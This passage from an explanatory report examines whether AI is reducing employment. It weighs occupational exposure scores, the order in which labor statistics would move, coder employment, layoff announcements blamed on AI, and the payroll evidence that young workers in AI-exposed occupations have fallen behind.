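This split matters for the employment studies because Brynjolfsson and colleagues find job losses among young workers mainly where automation dominates. But the classification describes how a user worked with Claude, which is weak evidence of what happens to a job. A bookkeeper may rewrite everything Claude produced in a "directive" exchange. And if a shop owner asks Claude to teach her bookkeeping, the conversation counts as augmentation, even if she then stops paying a bookkeeper.

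For most tasks, the split between augmentation and automation is also close to even. Steele and Cruz found that augmentation clearly outnumbered automation in only 223 of more than 17,000 tasks, mainly in teaching, counseling and scholarly writing.

### When the remaining tasks are essential

If the bookkeeper in the example signed off the accounts instead of going to the bank, and the law required a person to do it, both scores would stay the same, but the firm could no longer do without a bookkeeper. Massenkoff and McCrory cite work by Gans and Goldfarb on jobs in which every task has to go right for the result to be worth anything. In such jobs, employment might not change until AI has reached all the tasks.

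An average also doesn't show how exposure is spread across tasks. One occupation might have a β of 0.5 because every task is rated 0.5, and another because half its tasks are rated 1 and the rest 0. In a model by Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), higher average exposure generally reduces demand for an occupation. But when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, workers can move their time to the others, which reduces the fall in demand and can even reverse it.

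AI's effect on an occupation also depends on how difficult the remaining tasks are. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, explains that if the remaining work demands more expertise, fewer people qualify, and wages can rise while employment falls. If AI takes over the hardest part, more people qualify, and wages can fall while employment rises. An occupation could have the same exposure score in both cases.

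### A 2023 score in 2026

Eloundou and colleagues' raters had in mind a language model that could read at most 2,000 words at a time and had no access to recent facts. Researchers still use those ratings, although far more capable models now exist. If good software for reconciling bank statements now exists, the bookkeeper's 0.5 for that task should arguably be 1, which would raise β from 0.78 to 0.90. A study that only ranks occupations would be little affected if all the scores rose together, but AI agents have probably improved much faster at some kinds of work than at others, which could change the ranking.

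Rating the tasks again is difficult because the results depend on which model does the rating. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yin, Vu and Persico that gave the same rubric to three newer models. The highest of the three average exposure scores was 3.6 times the lowest. The models came from roughly the same period, so progress in AI can't explain most of that spread. Their ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work.

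Usage scores are updated, but they also change when the users change. Yin and Ogut found that 41.8 percent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking between the first and fifth releases of Anthropic's data, 14 months apart. They attribute this mainly to changes in who was using Claude and for what, since Anthropic launched a coding product between the two releases. Computing and mathematical work accounts for 3.4 percent of US employment but 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of business ones.

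Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers replaced statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries at the top of the ranking when Yin and Ogut reweighted observed exposure to match the workforce. The new ranking is not obviously better, because the correction favors large occupations that rarely appear in the conversations.

### What else exposed workers have in common

Most of the recent scores are highest for well-paid desk jobs. Massenkoff and McCrory found that, just before ChatGPT's launch, the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47 percent more than workers with no observed exposure. Of the exposed workers, 17.4 percent had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the others. Steele and Cruz cite a study by Lambert and Schindler in which exposure to generative AI had a correlation of 0.7 with whether a job can be done remotely. According to a Brookings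 review, exposed occupations may also differ from others in pandemic over-hiring, dependence on immigrants, or vulnerability to tariffs.

An exposure score can predict changes that AI didn't cause. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among the workers least exposed to AI, because they were more likely to have jobs that had to be done in person.

### How well the scores agree

A correlation of 1 means that two scores line up perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

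| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues' general score and language-model score | 0.98 |
| Different releases of Anthropic's usage data | 0.84 to 0.98 |
| Felten and colleagues' general score and a new AI-generated rating | 0.79 |
| Human and GPT-4 ratings for β | 0.59 |
| Scores based on conversations and workers' own reports of using AI | At most 0.41 |

The AI-generated rating comes from *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job advertisements, and the figures for usage data and workers' reports come from Yin and Ogut. The highest correlations are between scores that share most of their inputs. Observed exposure and β also overlap because of how they are built. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns that a similar score, which combines feasibility and usage, can't serve as independent evidence that workers have adopted AI.

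The lowest figure is the most worrying, because studies use these scores in place of data on actual use. Some of the disagreement may come from the survey, which has few respondents in many occupations. Scores from different periods can disagree even more. Lund and colleagues cite a comparison of scores from across a decade in which some were negatively correlated with each other, partly because the older ones were designed for other technologies.

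A conclusion is more credible if it holds under different exposure scores, as EIG (2025) reports its own findings do across five measures. But random errors in the scores can obscure an effect on every measure. Suppose AI has cut employment by 10 percent in the truly exposed half of occupations and has not affected the other half. If a score puts a third of each half in the wrong group, employment falls by 6.7 percent in the group labeled exposed and by 3.3 percent in the other. The measured gap would then be 3.3 percentage points instead of 10.

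Errors that depend on who uses a product can distort the result in either direction. When Yin and Ogut switched their data from consumer to business conversations with Claude and kept everything else the same, the estimated effect on employment changed from negative to positive, though the positive estimates were not statistically significant.

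## Which labor statistics would move first

Exposure scores suggest which occupations to watch, but not which of their statistics will change first. That depends on how employers cut back, and they usually start with the cuts that cost least and are easiest to reverse.

If the bookkeeping firm's AI system does more than the firm expected, the firm can withdraw a job advertisement the same day and stop using a freelancer for overflow work as soon as she finishes her current order. It can also cut overtime and leave a post empty when an employee quits. Dismissing employees has more drawbacks. An essay on the website *AI as Normal Technology* lists severance pay, lower morale, the risk of having to hire again, and the loss of know-how that workers need to get good results from AI. Ordinary departures would bring most firms to the same size as dismissals within a few years anyway.

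Freelance orders would probably move first, followed by vacancies, hires, hours, layoffs, pay, unemployment and participation. Pay probably changes late because employers seldom cut the wages of people they keep, and participation probably falls last because most people look for work for a while before giving up. The last few places are the least certain. Unemployment, for example, could rise before layoffs do, because a graduate who can't find a first job counts as unemployed straight away.

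Some evidence suggests that hiring changes before layoffs do. In the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's August 2025 surveys, very few businesses reported layoffs because of AI, but some were hiring less, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* SIEPR reports that human resources executives also say AI's effects are easier to see in merged roles and avoided hires than in layoffs. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used résumés to follow 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms. Junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to other firms, while senior employment barely changed.

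Hiring could fall even before AI is useful to the firm. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, point out that when both hiring and firing are costly, a firm that expects AI to replace some of its staff soon has a reason to freeze hiring and wait. If AI then disappoints, the firm will start hiring again.

### What would change the order

In a recession, firms that are short of money can't wait for workers to leave on their own. Vacancies, hours and layoffs then all move within a few months of each other, and some firms may also make AI-related cuts they had been putting off. Where strict dismissal rules make firing slow and expensive, employers adjust more through hiring and temporary contracts, so layoffs come later or not at all.

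Firms can make small cuts by not replacing people who leave, but a firm that loses 3 percent of its staff each month and hires nobody needs almost two years to shrink by half. If AI suddenly took over half the firm's work, waiting that long would mean paying a lot of people with little to do, so layoffs might come almost as soon as the hiring freeze. The drop in hiring that usually precedes layoffs therefore gives less warning the faster AI advances.

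### From fewer hires to fewer jobs

Consider an employer with 100 workers, 3 percent of whom leave each month. To stay the same size it hires three people a month. Now it cuts hiring by 20 percent, to 2.4 a month. Hires fall by the full 20 percent at once, but employment falls only from 100 to 99.4 in the first month. As the staff shrinks, fewer people leave, and employment settles at 80, where 3 percent of the staff is again 2.4 people. If a fraction r of the staff leaves each month, then after t months:

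employment = 80 + 20 × (1 − r)^t

| Months after the cut | 3% leave each month | 6% leave each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4 | 98.8 |
| 12 | 93.9 | 89.5 |
| 24 | 89.6 | 84.5 |
| 60 | 83.2 | 80.5 |
| Eventually | 80 | 80 |

Both employers cut hiring by the same proportion. After a year, the one with lower turnover has lost about 6 percent of its jobs, less than a third of the eventual fall, while the one with higher turnover has lost about 10 percent.

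A cut in hiring reduces employment fastest in groups with high turnover. Young workers change jobs more often than older workers, and they also leave their age group as they get older. About 2 percent of a group aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each month, and in jobs that require a degree, new hires have to fill nearly all of their places. Employment of young workers would therefore fall first even if employers cut hiring equally at every age. In payroll data from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has shrunk by 3.8 percent a year among workers aged 22 to 25 and grown by 1.1 percent a year across all ages. That difference alone doesn't prove that AI is worse for beginners than for experienced workers.

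In the example, the gap between the two columns peaks at about 5 points after two years and then closes. So a gap that kept widening for much longer would mean that employers were still cutting hiring, or were cutting it more for young workers.

Fewer hires don't always mean fewer jobs, either. If the share of workers leaving the first employer also fell by a fifth, from 3 to 2.4 percent a month, employment would stay at 100. This problem applies in 2026. In CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*, Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab said that hiring in finance and insurance had softened a little as those industries adopted AI, but that the whole labor market was "low-hire, low-fire". A fall in hires is a better sign that demand for workers is shrinking if quits have not also fallen.

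### Freelance work

Some of the earliest evidence of lost work after ChatGPT's launch came from freelance platforms. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compared Upwork freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT affected heavily, such as writing, with those in less affected occupations, before and after the launch. Freelancers in the affected occupations got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less.

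In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) measured client demand rather than freelancers' earnings. Within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, job posts for writing and coding fell 21 percent relative to posts for more manual work. Posts for image creation fell 17 percent after image generators came out.

These effects appeared quickly, even with AI far weaker than today's. But they were a poor guide to overall employment, since exposed occupations as a whole were still growing more than three years later. A shop owner who stops paying a freelancer for product descriptions may not employ anyone whose job AI could do. Freelance orders are probably most useful as a sign that clients find AI good enough for a particular kind of task.

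### Job postings

Postings for software developers on the job site Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023. In the example with 3 percent leaving each month, halving hires for two years would cut employment by about 26 percent. Yet Crane and Soto found that employment in coding occupations kept growing. Fewer programmers may have quit, leaving firms with fewer openings to refill, or firms may have advertised many more jobs during the boom than they filled. Either way, postings greatly exaggerated the change in employment.

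Developer postings have since recovered somewhat. According to a July 2026 Indeed Hiring Lab study cited by SIEPR, they grew faster over the previous year than postings for other occupations. AI coding tools improved greatly in that time, so the recovery is hard to reconcile with the simple view that better AI means fewer openings.

The timing of the earlier fall also fits that story poorly. Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published by the New York Fed, compares postings for occupations with high and low observed exposure to AI from 2018 to 2025. The more exposed occupations began to lose ground before the release of ChatGPT, the supposed cause, and the gap stopped growing after 2023. Within the exposed occupations, postings for junior and senior roles moved roughly in parallel.

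Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, tested whether firms that use AI post fewer jobs, which comparing occupations can't show. They used data from September 2023 to November 2025, with postings from Lightcast, which collects job advertisements from more than 65,000 sources. They measured AI adoption in two ways. For 72 industries, they used the share of businesses that told the Census Bureau they used AI or planned to. For about a million firms, they used the share of each firm's earlier postings that asked for experience with AI or machine learning. They then checked whether postings fell 1, 3, 6 or 12 months later.

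The estimates showed no sign of a fall. The industry estimates were mostly positive, though only one of the eight was statistically significant. The estimates for individual firms were much more precise. At a lag of one month, the coefficient for firms was 0.082. AI-related advertisements made up 1.6 percent of the average firm's postings, so the implied effect was an increase of about 0.13 percent. By 12 months the effect was practically zero.

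Liu and Webber acknowledge that a firm could be advertising fewer clerical jobs and more jobs of other kinds without changing its total. A firm that buys a ready-made AI product and stops hiring clerks may also never advertise for anyone with AI skills, in which case their firm-level measure would count it as not having adopted AI. The study is good evidence that firms building up AI expertise have not cut their recruitment, but weaker evidence about firms that simply buy AI to save on labor.

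### Headcount at firms that buy AI

Spending records come closer to identifying the second kind of firm. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, can see which of its customers pay for AI and how much. SIEPR summarizes a June 2026 study by Ramp Economics Lab in which firms increased employment by 10 percent in the two years after adopting business AI products. The firms that spent the most on AI per employee accounted for the growth.

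Firms that are doing well hire people and buy software at the same time, so AI may not have caused the growth. Ramp's customers are also disproportionately technology firms. If the heaviest spenders on AI began to employ fewer people while their sales kept growing, that would be a more worrying early warning than a fall in their job postings.

### Programmers

If AI is going to reduce employment in any large occupation, programming should be among the first. Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, used O*NET's ratings of how important programming is in each job to identify a group of coding occupations that makes up about 3.7 percent of US employment. In the monthly household survey, employment in these occupations grew by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 1 percent a year afterward.

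Part of this slowdown could reflect trouble in the industries where coders work. To allow for that, Crane and Soto estimated how many coders there would have been if coder jobs had grown as fast as other jobs in each industry. Suppose a software company has 400 coders, and the number of its other workers grows by 5 percent. At the same rate, the company would have 420 coders. If it has only 408, the shortfall of 12 reflects something that affected coders in particular.

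With this adjustment, growth in coder employment was still about 3.2 percentage points a year lower after ChatGPT's release than before. Over three years, that amounts to roughly 500,000 jobs that would otherwise have existed. Many would-be coders will have found other work, some of which may use their coding skills, so Crane and Soto do not claim that AI destroyed 500,000 jobs.

The method was checked on older cases, including bank tellers. Teller employment had been roughly flat since about 1980, even though cash machines took over much of the work. Because banking as a whole grew, the method still shows a large loss specific to tellers. So an occupation can lose a lot of work to a machine without its employment falling, and a raw count of tellers, or of programmers, would not show the loss.

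The result for coders may reflect AI, but the timing is ambiguous. The gap between actual and expected employment widened substantially only in mid-2024, which fits the arrival of better coding tools. However, a statistical test found a break in the trend in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto suspect that the test failed to separate the effect of AI from the end of the pandemic. A change in US tax law could also have reduced the hiring of coders in particular. From 2022, firms had to deduct the cost of research, including many developers' salaries, over several years instead of all at once. But the slowdown also appears in industries that employ few coders.

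The result also depends somewhat on how coders are defined. When Crane and Soto made the group about 25 percent larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates still pointed to a slowdown, but about half lost statistical significance. They found no break in coders' average pay. This is consistent with pay reacting later than hiring, though a change in the mix of workers could hide a break.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

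Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce each month and records the reasons they give. It has tracked AI as a reason since 2023. Its figures come out within days of the end of the month, before the official jobs report, so they get a lot of attention.

| Period | Cuts blamed on AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
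|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 5% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 71,321 | 9% |
| October 2026 | About 1,300 at most | 43,994 | Under 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

The totals come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. The AI counts for 2025 are in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025), and those for 2026 are in a report from the Chinese financial site 中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

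AI's share of announced job cuts roughly quadrupled in a year, partly because cuts for other reasons fell by half. The monthly number of cuts blamed on AI varies far more than AI's abilities could. Employers blamed AI for 112,713 cuts from January to July 2026, or about 16,000 a month, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The count averaged about 2,900 a month from August to October, then rose to nearly 21,000 in November. A few large announcements can produce such swings.

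November's cuts came from a wider range of employers. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer goods makers and insurers, not just technology companies, were now citing AI. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Much of that reduction could come from not replacing people who leave. Such announcements may come well before any change in employment, so they are an early signal, but companies can still change their plans.

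Many people suspect that firms blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice Sam Altman of OpenAI has called "AI-washing". Some companies hired too many people during the pandemic, and blaming AI looks better to investors than admitting the mistake. One commentator told CFO Brew that other firms are laying people off to free up money for AI projects. AI does contribute to those job losses, but it isn't doing the work of the people who were laid off. In Challenger's count, both kinds of layoff can look the same as layoffs where AI took over the work.

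The count can also be too low, so it isn't an upper limit on AI's effect. A firm that stops hiring because of AI makes no announcement, and a firm that fears bad publicity can call its cuts a restructuring. The 142,393 cuts in 2026 equal about 0.08 percent of the US labor force. Even if AI caused all of them and nobody found another job, they would raise the unemployment rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

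The total of announced job cuts is no more reliable. In October 2025 employers announced 153,074 cuts, the most for any October since 2003. Bloomberg's *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years* (2025) linked the rise partly to AI. A year later the October total was less than a third of that, and unemployment was still low.

### Ranking the signals

The table below lists the signals roughly from earliest to latest. The false-alarm ratings are judgments, because there have been too few episodes to calculate a rate. A false alarm is a change that looks like AI replacing workers but has another cause or soon reverses.

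| Signal | When it would probably move | False alarms | Usual cause of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance orders | Within months of a useful product | Frequent | Clients' budgets; work too minor to affect jobs |
| Layoff announcements citing AI | Unpredictable, sometimes years before the cuts | Very frequent | Employers choose which reason to give |
| Job postings | Within months, or on expectations alone | Frequent | Interest rates; the end of a hiring boom |
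| Hires in exposed occupations | Soon after postings | Moderate | Fewer people quitting |
| Hours | About the same time as hires | Frequent | Ordinary slowdowns |
| Employment in an exposed occupation, compared with its industries | One or two years after hires | Fairly rare | Tax changes; new job titles |
| Actual layoffs | After hires, unless the change is sudden | Frequent | Recessions |
| Pay in exposed occupations | Later | Moderate | Changes in who still has a job |
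| National unemployment rate | Late | Frequent | Recessions |
| Participation | Last | Frequent | Aging; more people studying |

Moving late does not make a statistic a more reliable sign of transformative AI. The unemployment rate is among the last to move, but it still rises in every recession. It can also fail to reflect job losses, as in November 2026, when it fell while employers were cutting jobs.

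Hires in exposed occupations are probably the best compromise, as long as researchers also count the people who leave. The official US survey of hires and separations breaks its figures down by industry, not by occupation or age, so researchers who want to know whether firms have stopped hiring young programmers have to use other records, mainly from payroll companies.

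## Employment of young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll records to track employment by age and occupation. They published the first version in August 2025 and updated it in November 2025 and August 2026. In the latest version, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of workers the same age in less exposed occupations.

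### The payroll sample

ADP runs payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a company joining or leaving ADP doesn't look like hiring or firing. They count only full-time workers under 70, which leaves 3.5 to 5 million people a month. In the 2025 data, they had 250,000 to 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 each month. The official household survey covers only 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages, too few to follow young workers in particular kinds of job.

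ADP translates more than 7,000 job titles into official occupation codes, but about 30 percent of workers have no recorded title. The 2025 analysis excluded those workers. For the August 2026 version, the researchers used workers' records from other months to fill in missing occupations where possible. They ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' β, split them into fifths, and tracked employment in each fifth for six age groups, from 22–25 to 50 and over.

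Compared with the whole economy, the sample has too many large firms, manufacturers, wholesalers and workers in exposed occupations, and too few shops and restaurants.

### The six facts

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the August 2026 results as six facts:

1. There is no sign of widespread job loss. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.
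2. Young workers in exposed occupations are 19 percent behind their less exposed peers. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
3. The gap has widened, from 15 percent in the data for July 2025.
4. It comes mainly from less hiring, not from more people leaving.
5. Young workers have lost ground in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mostly assists people, employment is flat or rising.
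6. Employers have adjusted the number of workers much more than base pay.

Total employment can keep growing while employment of young workers lags, because they are a small share of the workforce. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment in a similar ADP sample, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. In *AI and the US labour market*, a European Central Bank article, Moder and Pommer (2026) also describe AI's effect on total US employment as muted so far.

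Employment of young workers has declined in many of the occupations most exposed to AI, well beyond software development and customer service. By September 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its late-2022 peak, and employment of young customer service agents had fallen by a similar amount. Among occupations in the most exposed fifth, only about 30 percent employed more young workers in June 2026 than in November 2022, compared with about 60 percent in the least exposed fifth.

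### What the 19 percent is made of

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. If both groups start at 100, they end at 89 and 110. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so the exposed group is 19 percent below where it would be if it had grown like the other. (Subtracting instead of dividing gives a gap of 21 percentage points.)

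The 19 percent gap is therefore larger than the share of jobs lost. Employment in the exposed occupations fell by 11 percent, and the rest of the gap is growth they missed, assuming they would otherwise have grown as fast as the less exposed occupations.

The job losses can be roughly estimated from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's sample, which had 4.6 million workers in November 2022, about 340,000 of them aged 22 to 25. The two most exposed fifths of occupations employed about 57 percent of this age group, or 194,000 people. An 11 percent fall in that number is about 21,000 jobs. Counting missed growth, the shortfall is about 41,000 jobs, still less than 1 percent of all jobs in the sample. Less exposed occupations added about 15,000 young workers, so total employment in the age group fell by only about 2 percent.

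A gap between employment in exposed and less exposed occupations can open without any fall in total employment. Suppose that 57 of 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 43 in less exposed ones. If five of the 57 had started in less exposed occupations instead, the groups would be 52 and 48. The first would be 9 percent smaller and the second 12 percent larger, a relative gap of 18 percent, although all 100 would still have jobs. Each such person widens the gap by making the exposed group smaller and the comparison group larger.

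Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between the exposure fifths. But that check would miss a graduate who becomes a health aide because no software company is hiring, since she never held an exposed job. She may well be worse off, but she isn't unemployed. The gap between more and less exposed occupations can also understate AI's effect. If AI reduced hiring by the same proportion in every occupation, there would be no gap.

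### From 13 to 16 to 19 percent

The headline figure has risen with each version. The August 2025 abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Is AI making it harder to enter the labor market?* (2025) reprints, gives a relative decline of 13 percent. The figure rose to 16 percent in November and then 19 percent. Only the first two figures come from a regression that compares workers within the same firm, so the three do not form a single series.

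The regression deals with the possibility that young people in exposed occupations happen to work for firms that are struggling for other reasons. For each age group it has roughly this form:

log(expected employment) = firm-by-fifth effect + firm-by-month effect + γ

The firm-by-fifth effect controls for each firm's usual mix of occupations. The firm-by-month effect removes anything, such as a lost contract, that changes employment in all of a firm's occupations by the same proportion in a given month. γ is the remaining change in employment in an exposed fifth since the autumn of 2022, relative to the least exposed fifth.

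Suppose a firm has 100 young workers in the most exposed occupations and 50 in the least exposed. After a bad year it has 80 and 45. The firm-by-month effect accounts for the 10 percent fall in the least exposed group. The same fall would have left 90 workers in the most exposed group, and the actual 80 is 0.89 of that. γ is the logarithm of 0.89, about −0.12, which is close to the August 2025 estimate for the most exposed fifth.

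The headline percentages look slightly too high for these estimates. The November estimate, a γ of −0.15 (a decline of 15 log points), corresponds to a fall of 14 percent. The published 16 percent seems to come from the reverse comparison, since if one group is 14 percent smaller than another, the other is 16 percent larger. The August estimate of −0.117 corresponds to a fall of 11 percent.

The change of measure makes much more difference than this, as a comparison of the two on old and new data shows.

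| Measure for ages 22–25 | Data to July 2025 | Data to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the top two fifths and the bottom three | 15% | 19% |
| Within firms, most exposed fifth against least exposed (γ) | −0.117 | −0.053 |
| Within firms, second most exposed fifth against least exposed (γ) | −0.105 | −0.128 |

On the original measure, the estimate for the most exposed fifth of occupations has more than halved and is no longer statistically significant, while the estimate for the next fifth has held up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the within-firm estimates are sensitive to improvements in how they match occupations to exposure scores and fill in missing job titles. With looser rules about which firms to include, both estimates are significant, at −0.068 and −0.113.

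They now emphasize the simpler gap because it "requires no modeling choices". It is easier to check, but it still depends on how they divide occupations into exposed and less exposed, and it includes the effects of any trouble at particular firms, which the regression would have removed.

The within-firm estimates may also be too small. They exclude firms that employ no one in the least exposed occupations, such as a small software company with only office staff. And if AI led a call center company to shrink every department equally, the firm-by-month effect would absorb the whole decline. The evidence that employment of exposed young workers has fallen behind is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of how far.

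### Hiring, automation and book learning

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured hiring and separation rates by dividing each 12-month total by the number of workers a year earlier. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at every age and level of exposure. Among young workers, the separation rate fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so separations can't explain the gap in employment. For employment to fall, hiring had to drop by more than separations did.

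The most specific evidence that AI played a role is the difference between automation and assistance. The researchers compared the change in each occupation's employment with three measures of how people use Claude for its tasks: total use, automated use and complementary use, where AI assists the worker. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment was about 10 percent lower for each additional standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of automated use. The difference was about 4 percent at ages 26 to 30 and under 1 percent at 50 and over. Among workers in their forties and older, employment was slightly higher in occupations with more complementary use.

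Factors such as interest rates or remote work don't naturally explain this pattern. Still, the classification of conversations with Claude is weak evidence of what employers do. The bookkeeper described earlier, for example, rewrites everything in a "directive" exchange. The fall in young workers' employment was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most, at about 19 percent in the most exposed fifth. Those states probably also have more technology firms, which weakens the comparison.

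The November 2025 version suggested that AI might affect beginners most because of the kind of knowledge they have, and the August 2026 version adds evidence on this. Codified knowledge can be written down and taught, such as accounting rules or programming syntax. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, such as sensing when a client is about to leave. A language model trained on text should be better at codified knowledge, which is mostly what new graduates have.

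To test this idea, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, rate 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 for each type of knowledge. They averaged the ratings by occupation and classified each occupation as high or low depending on whether its rating was above the average worker's. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge. Employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations where tacit knowledge matters more.

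The result for experienced workers is the more robust of the two because it holds after controlling for the share of workers with degrees. The result for young workers loses its statistical significance with that control, which is unsurprising because the instructions to the model defined codified knowledge partly as what people learn through formal education. The test can't really separate the effect of AI replacing book learning from other reasons graduates may have had a bad few years.

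### Where the gap shrinks

The same problem affects the main result. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) list education among their reasons for caution in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the latest version. They also point out that some of the trends began before generative AI, and do not claim to have measured its causal effect.

Among firms with records since 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the estimate to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. Among firms with records since 2021, the same adjustment reduces the estimate from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

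Controlling for college education gives smaller estimates, but not necessarily better ones. The control is needed if the pandemic damaged graduates' education or something else reduced demand for them, but it removes part of AI's effect if AI replaces knowledge that people learn in college. It is hard to tell from the data whether the control is appropriate, because there are very few highly educated workers in unexposed occupations to compare with. In every occupation in the least exposed fifth, at most 35 percent of workers have degrees. However, among occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, employment of young workers still fell in the most exposed group and grew in the least exposed, so education can't be the whole explanation.

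The American Community Survey, a large yearly national survey by the Census Bureau, shows a much smaller gap between the most and least exposed fifths than the ADP data do. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 2 percentage points in the survey, which is within the margin of error, and 13 points in the ADP data.

| Young workers, 2022 to 2024 | Gap in ADP data (points) | Gap in national survey (points) |
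|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The two sources give similar results for professional services, information and finance. They differ most for schools, hospitals and government, where the survey shows gains for exposed young workers. Those employers employ about 24 percent of young workers in the survey but only 16 percent in the ADP sample. Some of the difference comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents. Without the weights, the survey's overall gap is 4.7 points, still little more than a third of ADP's.

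The evidence for a large gap is good in the white-collar industries where people use AI most, but much weaker for the country as a whole. Perhaps young people who would have joined banks and software companies are going to hospitals and city governments instead.

### Official records and résumés

The Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which use administrative records linking employers to their workers, provide the closest thing to a check with wider coverage. Tucker (2026), in *You’re (not) Hired*, compared workers aged 22 to 24 across combinations of industry and state, such as insurance in Ohio. In the most exposed fifth of these combinations, statistically adjusted employment for this age group fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries remained stable. The decline came mainly from reduced hiring. The pattern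 appears in most sectors, so technology companies alone don't explain it.

By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but only because there were fewer workers to divide the hires by, so anyone watching only that rate would think the problem had passed. The employer in the previous section that cut hiring by a fifth would also see its hiring rate recover once its staff had shrunk by a fifth.

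Tucker finds that hires fell immediately after ChatGPT came out. This timing makes it less likely that AI was already doing young people's work, because few firms could have reorganized so quickly around such an early system. Employers may have cut hiring in anticipation of AI's effects, or something else may have caused the drop. The study also finds some shifts in trend around the start of the pandemic, which a later section discusses.

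Hosseini and Lichtinger used résumés to compare employment at firms that adopted generative AI with employment at other firms. They identified adopters by job postings for "AI integrators", people hired to bring generative AI into the business. According to AI World's summary, junior hiring at adopters slowed in the first quarter of 2023. The effect was strongest for people from middle-ranking educational backgrounds. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab adds that junior employment fell most in the most exposed occupations, and that tasks AI can do have been disappearing from advertisements for junior jobs.

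This design can show whether the firms that use AI are the ones that stopped hiring beginners, which ADP's anonymous records can't. But firms that advertise for AI integrators are unusual, and they may have changed their hiring for other reasons.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Klein Teeselink's 2025 study *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, which used LinkedIn data, also found declines in AI-exposed entry-level employment in Britain. SIEPR says the negative effects on young workers' hiring in the US and Britain began in 2022. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so AI can explain little of any fall in hiring that year.

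### Fewer hires and fewer departures in France

France is a useful comparison because its permanent contracts give employees strong protection. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France post, October 2026) that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. The analysis covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

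In press coverage, Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports a shortfall of 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 percent fall in junior hires in office occupations and notes that the jobs easiest to do from home are also the easiest to automate.

However, Bergeaud and colleagues also found that fewer contracts were ending, so 75,000 fewer new contracts does not mean 75,000 fewer jobs. They found no significant difference in total employment between firms that reported using AI intensively and other firms. The drop in hiring makes it harder for young people to get hired, but it is weak evidence that firms need fewer workers.

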